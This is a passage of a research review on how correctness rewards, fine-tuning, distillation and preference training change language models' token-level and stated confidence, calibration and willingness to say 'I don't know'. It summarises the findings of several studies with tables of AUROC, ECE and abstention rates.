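Jin and colleagues interpret the narrower gap as a loss of discrimination, which is plausible, but the averages alone don't show it. Log-probabilities can't rise above zero, so they get closer together as a model assigns higher probability to each token it generates. Halving every solution's log-probability would halve the gap between right and wrong solutions without changing their order, so AUROC would stay the same.

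### One starting model, three kinds of training

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compared training methods by applying each to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same pool of mathematics problems. They trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained another with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. They trained a third by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and the larger model supplies target probabilities for every token.

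Li and colleagues measured confidence at each token from the 20 most likely candidates for that position:

confidence = −(1/20) × Σ log p(candidate)

The score is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very negative logarithms, which the minus sign makes positive. With two candidates, probabilities of 50% and 50% give a score of 0.69, while 99% and 1% give 2.31.

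Before any reasoning, they took the score at the first token of the response and tested whether it was higher for problems the model would go on to solve, meaning those where the most common of its sampled answers was right. During the reasoning, they stopped a solution if its average score over recent tokens fell below a threshold. After the reasoning, they averaged the score over each complete solution and took a vote among the 10% of solutions with the highest averages. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that early and late readings can differ because confidence before reasoning is about whether the model can solve the question, while confidence afterwards is about whether a particular answer is right.

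The averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems were:

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all solutions | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Correctness rewards | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

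Rewards produced the worst signal before reasoning and the most useful one afterwards.

#### The inverted signal before reasoning

At an AUROC of 0.320, the early score still separates solved problems from unsolved ones, but in the wrong direction. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the unsolved one has the higher confidence about 68% of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean no separation. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than the starting model's 0.594.

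Here the old way of reading the signal fails and a new one works, just as a frozen probe fails and a refit probe works. But developers would need problems with known answers to discover the reversal. Until they did, a system that skipped low-confidence problems would do worse than one that skipped problems at random.

The evidence for the reversal is stronger on some tests than on others. On MATH500, the largest of the four sets, the AUROC was clearly inverted at 0.255. On the 2024 AIME it was 0.464, which is close to chance for such a small set. The lowest figure, 0.180, came from the 2023 AMC, another American competition, but the model solved 87% of those problems, so the figure depends on how it scored a few failures. The starting model's early signal was also weak, and was already slightly inverted on the AMC problems, at 0.415.

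This measure needs caution because it uses only the probabilities for the first token. A solution might begin with "To", "First" or "Let's", and the score measures how strongly the model prefers one of these openings. Rewards could change that preference for reasons unrelated to difficulty, for example by teaching the model to use a fixed opening for some types of problem. The result shows that first-token confidence became misleading, but the activations at the same point could still contain a good estimate of difficulty.

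#### The better signal after reasoning

Filtering by confidence raised the reward-trained model's voting accuracy by 5.4 points on average. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7% on the 2025 AIME but stayed at 87.0% on the AMC. An AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gain there amounts to three or four more problems solved. Li and colleagues averaged each result over five repetitions, which reduces the noise from sampling but not from the small number of problems.

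The filter compares solutions to the same problem. The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* was much weaker at this than at identifying which questions a model could answer, and the reward-trained model shows the opposite pattern. This may be because GRPO scores attempts at the same problem against each other. That directly encourages token probabilities to differ between good and bad solutions to one problem, but nothing in the calculation encourages higher probabilities on easy problems than on hard ones.

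Li and colleagues also tracked confidence over the course of each solution. In the reward-trained model, right and wrong solutions had almost the same confidence until the model chose an approach, and then they separated. The model with supervised fine-tuning had a steadier gap between right and wrong solutions throughout, which made it the best suited to stopping bad solutions early. On the 2024 AIME, stopping low-confidence solutions raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% while using only 30% of the tokens. In the distilled model, right solutions had higher confidence early on, but wrong ones had higher confidence later. Averaging over the whole solution mixed the two periods, and filtering by confidence made that model's votes less accurate.

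The researchers then used only the part of each solution where confidence was informative. For the reward-trained model, that was the last 40%, and a vote among the most confident 5% of solutions reached 63.5% accuracy. They chose the range using results from the 2024 AIME, one of the four test sets, so part of the improvement could come from that choice. But the method also raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME, from 29.3% to 44.0%.

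These results seem to conflict with those of Jin and colleagues, who found that GRPO brought the probabilities of right and wrong solutions closer together. But the two studies started from different models and used different scores, and a gap between averages doesn't measure how well a score picks among solutions to one problem. The training settings may also matter. Li and colleagues used an entropy coefficient of 0.001, and a bonus of that size reduced the narrowing in Jin and colleagues' experiments. Without it, the signal after reasoning might have been weaker.

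Li and colleagues tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, which had already been instruction-trained, and only on mathematics. Within those limits, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that correctness rewards simply erase confidence information, because the same training reversed one confidence measure and improved another.

### Final tokens that copy the reasoning

When a model reasons and then picks an option, the probability of the chosen letter or label seems a natural measure of confidence. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, tested this measure on multiple-choice questions about common sense and on judgments of whether a prompt is safe. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a correctness reward. On CommonsenseQA,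 the results for the smallest and largest models were:

| Training | Accuracy, 1.7B | ECE, 1.7B | Accuracy, 8B | ECE, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.5% | 0.299 | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 0.074 | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| GRPO | 73.7% | 0.244 | 83.8% | 0.148 |

The models were very overconfident both before and after GRPO. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, that gives an average of about 97% before GRPO and 98% afterwards. The ECE fell only because more of the answers were correct. The starting models, which Yaldiz and colleagues call "base", are the finished Qwen3 models. These had already learned to reason from the outputs of larger models.

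The models trained with supervised fine-tuning look much better calibrated here, but they also learned to give the label immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. The difference could come from the reasoning as much as from the reward.

To find out why the final token's probability was so high, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from the starting models. In every combination of model and dataset, at least 94% of the responses gave the chosen label a probability above 0.99, whether or not the label was right. The researchers argue that GRPO can't improve calibration because it has almost no responses with moderate confidence to reinforce. A plain correctness reward wouldn't favor those responses anyway, because it doesn't depend on confidence.

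They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning it had written for another question, which led to a different label. The model switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, still with a probability close to 1. It was apparently copying its final token from the conclusion of the reasoning. The token's probability showed how clearly the reasoning pointed to a label, but almost nothing about whether the label was right.

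A model's uncertainty can therefore disappear from the final token's probability but remain visible elsewhere. Suppose a model reasons through a question ten times, answers A six times and B four times, and gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.99 each time. Its confidence is 99% if measured by the final token's probability, but 60% if measured by agreement among its answers. The activations may contain more information, since the well-calibrated probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* used activations from just before the point where a model would write such a token.

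Agreement between answers avoids the problem with final tokens, but it requires many full solutions to each question and isn't always the best measure for reasoning models. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that agreement and the models' stated confidence both improved with more samples, but that agreement consistently performed worse.

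## The confidence a model states in words

Stated confidence is the kind users see, and it takes only one sample to measure, whereas agreement takes many. A correctness reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so training should change it only as a side effect of learning to answer. Damani and colleagues measured this side effect and also tested a reward that does depend on stated confidence.

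### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on one of two sets of problems. The first had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed. One question is about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, but its paragraphs only describe his films. The second set had 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the distortion that Bereket and Leskovec found can't explain the results.

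One version of the model got an ordinary correctness reward. Another also stated a confidence q, from 0 to 1, and received

reward = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers call this method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). With 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence earns only −0.01.

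They prove two things about this reward. For any answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right. And if the model always states that chance honestly, it earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right. The second result matters because a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model says so, its average reward is

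p − [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = p²

which rises with p. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns 0.09 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing.

A logarithmic penalty doesn't have this property. Under it, the same honest attempt would score about −0.31, which is less than a deliberately wrong answer would score. In a small guessing game designed to leave the model very uncertain, a model trained with this penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Its accuracy fell to 0%, compared with 34.4% under the Brier penalty. The logarithmic penalty caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, so the danger depends on the task.

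The main results, with "other questions" averaged over six datasets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models, were:

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared on HotpotQA) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
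| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| None (compared on mathematics) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics, correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Correctness rewards reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37 by raising accuracy to 63%. ECE would have fallen further, to about 0.30, if average confidence had stayed at the base model's level of about 93%, but the model became even more confident. On the other questions, where accuracy barely changed, the extra confidence raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

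The HotpotQA model trained for correctness seems to have stated a confidence close to 100% for nearly every answer. Its ECE matches its error rate on all eight datasets reported for it. On SimpleQA, for example, it got 87.6% of questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.88. On CommonsenseQA, it got 9.2% wrong and had an ECE of 0.09. Model C in the ten-answer example likewise gave every answer the same confidence.

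RLCR was much better calibrated at almost the same accuracy, but not on every dataset. On CommonsenseQA, the model trained on HotpotQA with RLCR was right 91.3% of the time but was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.30. The correctness-only model had a much better ECE because it stated about 100% confidence, which is nearly right on an easy test, but its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.73 for RLCR.

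On HotpotQA, the reward accounts for most of the difference between the RLCR model and the correctness-only model. The RLCR models also wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a number, but without it the HotpotQA model's ECE was still only 0.09. The correctness-only model's ECE was 0.34 when it wrote such an analysis.

The correctness-only model's outputs held information about its accuracy that its stated confidence didn't convey. On HotpotQA, the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, and a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge its solutions scored 0.66, though a linear probe reached only 0.55. On mathematics, the token probabilities were close to chance at 0.52, but the separate judge scored 0.78.

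### How little the starting model's confidence was worth

These results are weak evidence that training with rewards made the model's stated confidence less informative, because the base model's stated confidence was already nearly useless. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.54, barely above chance, and fell only to 0.50 after training. On SimpleQA, the base model stated about 95% confidence on average but was right 13.5% of the time. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the three models each gave a different wrong name. The base model stated 95% confidence, the correctness-only model 100%, and the RLCR model 25%.

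The researchers also asked the models for their confidence in different ways. They instructed the base model to include a confidence with its answer. They let the correctness-only model answer first, then added a sentence that said thinking time had ended and asked for a number from 0 to 100. When that model analyzed its uncertainty first, its ECE on unfamiliar questions was 0.39 instead of 0.46, about the same as the base model's 0.40. The apparent harm on these questions may therefore come partly from how the researchers asked.

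Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training on an instruction-trained OLMo 2 model and on Qwen3-8B. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, also trained Qwen3-8B for correctness, using mathematics problems, and tested it on 16 benchmarks. Adding ECE to accuracy, as before, gives a rough estimate of average stated confidence:

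| Starting model and test | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, HotpotQA | 16.4% → 61.7% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 95% → 100% | 0.55 → 0.51 |
| OLMo 2 7B, other questions | 47.8% → 50.8% | 0.48 → 0.48 | 96% → 99% | 0.56 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 95% → 99% | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, other questions | 62.8% → 65.5% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 91% → 95% | 0.59 → 0.62 |
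| Qwen3-8B (Wang), mathematics | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 94% → 96% | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B (Wang), general questions | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 92% → 95% | 0.66 → 0.64 |

Estimated confidence rose by 2 to 5 percentage points in every row, even where accuracy rose only a little or fell. Such a consistent rise suggests a side effect of the pressure to answer, not just neglect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition mathematics similarly rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during GRPO.

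AUROC shows no such trend. The last two rows are the most informative because the starting model's stated confidence in those rows separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Correctness rewards changed its AUROC by less than 0.02. But this starting model was the finished Qwen3-8B, so the comparison can't show how its earlier training affected its stated confidence.

The models' stated confidence had little room to rise with further training because it was already high. Before that training, Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3 7B and a small Gemma 4 model. Fewer than 5% of each model's responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the stated values clustered on a few high numbers even when the answers were wrong.

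### Whether reasoning models state their confidence better

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* seems to contradict the claim that reward training makes stated confidence worse. It compares six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-trained models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered questions from six datasets and then chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on all three measures: ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

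Greater accuracy doesn't explain all of this. On the factual questions in NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart (57.0% against 64.0%), but it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). The total of 33 needs some caution because the published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical on every dataset. This is probably a copying error, and it puts six of the comparisons in doubt.

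The researchers attribute the advantage to "slow thinking", in which a model considers alternatives, checks its work and changes direction. To test this, they cut off the models' reasoning at 11 points, from the start to the end, and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. Calibration generally improved steadily as the reasoning models reasoned for longer, but not as the ordinary models did. On TriviaQA, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's ECE fell from 0.150 with no reasoning to 0.042 with all of it, and its AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.782. Its accuracy rose only from 69.7% to 72.7%.

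They also edited R1-Distill's reasoning before asking for its confidence. Removing the alternatives and changes of direction raised ECE on TriviaQA to 0.161 and lowered AUROC to 0.734. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" also made the model more overconfident, with an ECE of 0.109, but AUROC rose to 0.837. After that edit, the model stated either 95% or 65% for almost every answer, and the answers at 95% were usually right. The hedging phrases had lowered its average confidence without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones.

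Ordinary models improved too when the researchers showed them three examples of slow reasoning written by R1-Distill. On TriviaQA, the results were:

| Ordinary model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.9% → 70.9% | 0.135 → 0.091 | 0.714 → 0.784 |
| GLM-4-32B | 78.3% → 80.0% | 0.150 → 0.029 | 0.631 → 0.796 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 72.8% → 70.8% | 0.118 → 0.096 | 0.712 → 0.798 |

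The examples changed only the prompt, so these models must already have been able to state their confidence more informatively. Rewards can't have caused the improvement, because no training took place.

#### Rewards or imitation

The six reasoning models learned to reason in different ways. R1-Distill learned only by imitation, so its advantage over ordinary Qwen2.5 says nothing directly about what correctness rewards do. OR1-Preview provides a better test, because its developer, Skywork, made it by giving R1-Distill further reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The three models had these results on the two factual datasets:

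| Model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill (imitation) | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| OR1-Preview (imitation, then rewards) | 0.052 | 0.795 | 0.219 | 0.759 |

Most of the improvement in calibration was present after imitation. Rewards then made ECE slightly worse and AUROC slightly better. AUROC rose on two of the four harder datasets and fell on the other two. This agrees with the results for Qwen3-8B, where correctness rewards also had little effect on how well a reasoning model's stated confidence ranked its answers.

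This removes much of the conflict with Damani and colleagues' findings. Their base model had no earlier training in slow reasoning, and the correctness reward taught it little of that skill on HotpotQA, where its responses averaged only 92 tokens. The reasoning models had learned to check alternatives before stating their confidence. Rewarding correct answers could still improve stated confidence indirectly, if it taught a model to reason this way because doing so produced more right answers. Neither study isolates that effect. Doing so would require a base model that learns long reasoning from rewards alone.

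Reasoning models can be better calibrated than ordinary ones and still be badly overconfident. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and they became more overconfident when the researchers had them reason more. The study didn't include matching ordinary models, so it doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning models are better calibrated.

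The two studies' findings on longer reasoning are harder to reconcile, but they may have covered different ranges of reasoning length, since one cut normal reasoning short and the other raised the model's reasoning effort. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* found that adding "Wait" to force models past their normal stopping point didn't reliably improve calibration further. Mei and colleagues also used a second pass to look for flaws in a model's finished reasoning, which improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made it worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

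The advantage may also depend on the questions. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports only minor differences between instruction-trained and reasoning models on short factual questions, and suggests that these questions need little reasoning.

### Components that write high confidence

A model's stated confidence can be too high even when its outputs contain better information. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network responsible. They studied instruction-trained, 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

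To measure the tendency towards high confidence before the model wrote a number, they used its logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities:

score = average logit of high numbers − average logit of low numbers

The high numbers ran from 70 to 99 and the low ones from 0 to 30. The researchers then took questions the model had got wrong, replaced its answer in the conversation with the right one and recalculated the score. Oddly, the right answer often made the model less confident. The researchers selected the questions where the score fell sharply and traced which components accounted for the change.

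A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the high-confidence score. In the Qwen model, eight of the ten most important components on one dataset were also in the top ten on both other datasets. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the score in the four combinations of model and dataset tested.

The researchers then checked whether these components were responding to the truth of the answer. They replaced the Qwen model's wrong answers with four kinds of alternative. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, which the model had answered with "architect", the alternatives were:

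| Replacement | Example | Average change in score, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| The right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whether the new answer was right, wrong or absurd. Attribution also found mostly the same components each time, including seven to ten of the original top ten. These components seem to raise confidence in an answer because the model chose it, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

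Stated confidence may still depend partly on correctness. The control covered one model and one dataset, and the researchers had selected questions on which the right answer lowered confidence. On some other questions the right answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components for those questions were entirely different. A model may therefore contain some components that respond to correctness and others that raise its stated confidence.

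Weakening the overconfident components brought the models' stated confidence much closer to their actual accuracy. Zhao and colleagues subtracted part of these components' typical high-confidence activity while the model was rating its answers. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best setting reduced ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave similar results. However, a standard statistical rescaling of the stated numbers achieved a lower ECE in all four of the researchers' comparisons. The intervention may therefore have worked mainly by lowering confidence. The study doesn't report AUROC, which would show whether the intervention also made the models better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

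The study examined only finished models, so it doesn't show which stage of training produced these components. Correctness rewards might strengthen them, which would raise stated confidence while leaving the rest of the model's self-knowledge intact. Testing this would require tracing the same components before and after the reward stage.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

Another kind of reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, directly influences the confidence a model states. Developers train a separate reward model on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Unlike a program that checks only the final answer, the reward model scores the whole response, including any statement of confidence.

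Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether such models prefer confident wording. They took pairs of good and bad responses from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). A reward model called ArmoRM made these choices:

| Comparison | Preferred | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
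| Good response against bad, no confidence stated | good: 2,737 | bad: 231 |
| Same good response, high against low confidence | high: 2,884 | low: 89 |
| Same bad response, high against low confidence | high: 2,598 | low: 374 |
| Bad response with high confidence against good with low | bad: 1,754 | good: 1,198 |

When neither response stated a confidence, ArmoRM scored the better one higher 92% of the time. But it also favored high confidence almost regardless of quality, so strongly that it chose the worse response in most pairs where that response stated higher confidence. A model trained with DPO, which can also score responses, had a weaker form of the same bias, favoring high confidence for about 60% of both good and bad responses.

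Maximizing such a reward encourages a model to sound certain whatever it knows. It is less clear how much this happens in practice. Leng and colleagues' main results are mixed, although they describe ordinary preference training as harmful to calibration. They tested Llama 3 8B on six datasets before and after training, with and without step-by-step reasoning. ECE fell in nine of the 12 cases, partly because accuracy often rose. With Mistral 7B, ECE rose in eight of 12 cases, mostly by very small amounts.

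The bias had a clearer effect in Llama when some training prompts asked for a confidence score, which exposed the stated number to the reward model. ECE was higher than after ordinary preference training in nine of the 12 cases. On multiple-choice science questions answered without reasoning, accuracy was about the same, but AUROC was 0.505 instead of 0.651, so the stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Mistral showed no consistent effect, with ECE higher in six cases and lower in six.

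Many commercial models are trained with both preference data and correctness rewards. Confident wording in a finished model may therefore come from a reward model that scored it higher, and correctness rewards do not penalize it.

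## Answering or saying "I don't know"

A correctness reward gives no credit for "I don't know", so its clearest effect should be on how often a model abstains. Several experiments have found that abstention falls sharply with this training. A model that abstains less may have learned more of the answers, or it may only have become more willing to guess.

### Mathematics problems with no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested models on unsolvable mathematics problems. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite about 40,000 competition problems, for example by deleting a key fact, making one vague or adding an impossible condition. A problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became one about subsets of "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged that about 87% of the rewrites had worked. The test used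 246 rewrites that people had verified.

Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Shi and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on the original, answerable problems, rewarding correct answers. All four then refused fewer unanswerable questions. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards. In other cases refusals fell by more than 80%. Refusals were already uncommon before training, when the models refused at most about 20% of unanswerable questions on average.

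The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those. Compared with training on answerable problems only, the results were:

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable mathematics | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, 2023 AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
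| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The AMC set has only 40 problems, so a loss of 8 points is about three problems. The smallest model refused most unanswerable problems only once they made up 30% of the mix. Larger shares lowered accuracy more. When half the problems in the mix were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable ones fell from about 55% to 45%.

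Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, because training on mathematics also increased refusals of factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" But all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so a model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also refuse many factual questions it could answer. The evidence is better for mathematics, where accuracy would have fallen much further if the models had refused indiscriminately.

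### New skill or a lower criterion

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, studied agents that search Wikipedia to answer questions requiring several facts. These questions all have answers, so an agent that says "I don't know" is reporting its own limits. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReSearch, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained with GRPO and a correctness reward. Both had instructions to say "I don't know" if they couldn't solve a question. Accuracy was 41.25% for the original model and 51.25% for the trained one, while "I don't know" fell from 18.75% of responses to 3.65%. The remaining responses were wrong:

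before: 100 − 41.25 − 18.75 = 40.0%

after: 100 − 51.25 − 3.65 = 45.1%

The trained agent therefore gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The percentages fit the paper's validation set of 80 questions. If they come from that set, the original model got 33 right and 32 wrong and abstained on 15, while the trained model got 41 right and 36 wrong and abstained on three. Three out of 80 is 3.75%, so the published 3.65% may be a misprint. The four extra wrong answers could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 15 abstentions to three is much less likely to be.

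If the trained model still got everything right that the original did, it had eight new right answers, so new competence explains at most eight of those 12 lost abstentions. It explains all eight only if the original model had abstained on every question that the trained model newly got right. If the new right answers were instead spread evenly over the 47 questions the original had got wrong or skipped, only two or three would be former abstentions (8 × 15/47 ≈ 2.6), and the other nine or so lost abstentions would reflect a lower criterion.

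The agent did gain skill. On the full test sets, with neither model abstaining, the original averaged 41.2% and ReSearch 50.3%, so most of the improvement didn't come from answering questions the original would have declined. But training also removed most of the original model's abstentions, which had been well chosen. When allowed to abstain, the original did so on about 19% of questions, and its overall accuracy fell by only about 2 points. Roughly one in nine of the answers it withheld would therefore have been right, compared with nearly half of those it gave.

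In *BAPO*, the correctness-trained agent came from another group. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, did the training themselves, using GRPO with a plain correctness reward on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, a factual set. The results on held-out questions were:

| Starting model | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.7% → 56.3% | 6.0% → 0% | 55.3% → 43.7% |
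| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.0% → 37.0% | 32.5% → 0% | 44.5% → 63.0% |

After training, wrong answers fell for Llama, which had rarely abstained before and learned a lot, but rose by 18.5 points for Qwen, which had abstained on almost a third of the questions. A correctness reward can therefore raise or lower wrong answers, depending on how much the model abstained beforehand. Both trained models still got a large share of the questions wrong and never said "I don't know", so greater competence can't explain why they stopped abstaining.

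Another way to separate skill from criterion is to compare accuracy on questions that both models attempt. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, do this for factual questions. Besides the 14-billion-parameter comparison described earlier, they report two larger ones:

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy, shared questions | ECE, shared questions |
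|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (imitation) | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Imitation training made the Qwen models abstain far less often. Their accuracy on shared questions hardly changed, so the drop looks like a lower threshold for answering. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate and better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3, though Tu and colleagues report only modest accuracy on the questions that R1 attempted and V3 didn't. R1's training also included supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either.

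### Unanswerable questions and unknown facts

Failing to notice that a question can't be answered as asked is different from failing to admit that one doesn't know a fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. Even a model that knew everything about prednisone should ask for the dog's weight. To notice that the weight is missing, the model has to examine the question rather than the limits of its own knowledge.

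Correctness rewards could cause this failure without affecting a model's sense of which facts it knows. If every training problem has an answer, a model loses no reward by treating all problems as answerable. Adding unanswerable problems to the training mix would correct that, but it wouldn't necessarily teach the model to say "I don't know" when it can't recall a fact, such as someone's birthday.

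AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with missing information, false premises or answers that nobody knows. Two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, abstained on 24% fewer of these questions, on average, than the ordinary models they came from. Both learned to reason by imitation, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

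Kirichenko and colleagues provide better evidence from Tülu 3, an open model family with a published checkpoint after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training increased appropriate abstention in most categories, and the RLVR stage then reduced it. The pattern was consistent across the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. Questions with missing context were an exception, because abstention there had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers used a small language model to judge whether each response abstained. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between stages are uncertain.

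More reasoning didn't help the models abstain on unanswerable questions. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed level on one set of unanswerable problems and fell on another. The models' reasoning often expressed doubt that their final answers left out. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. In these cases the model seems to have recognized that the question was unanswerable and answered anyway. But doubt in the reasoning is an imperfect sign that a question is unanswerable, because models like s1.1 also express doubt on problems they can solve. Counting such doubt as abstention caught more unanswerable questions but also flagged more answerable ones.

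A system prompt that described when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, with no significant rise in unnecessary abstentions. This is some evidence that the models could still distinguish questions they should answer from ones they shouldn't, but weren't applying that distinction by default. But Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix a basic weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

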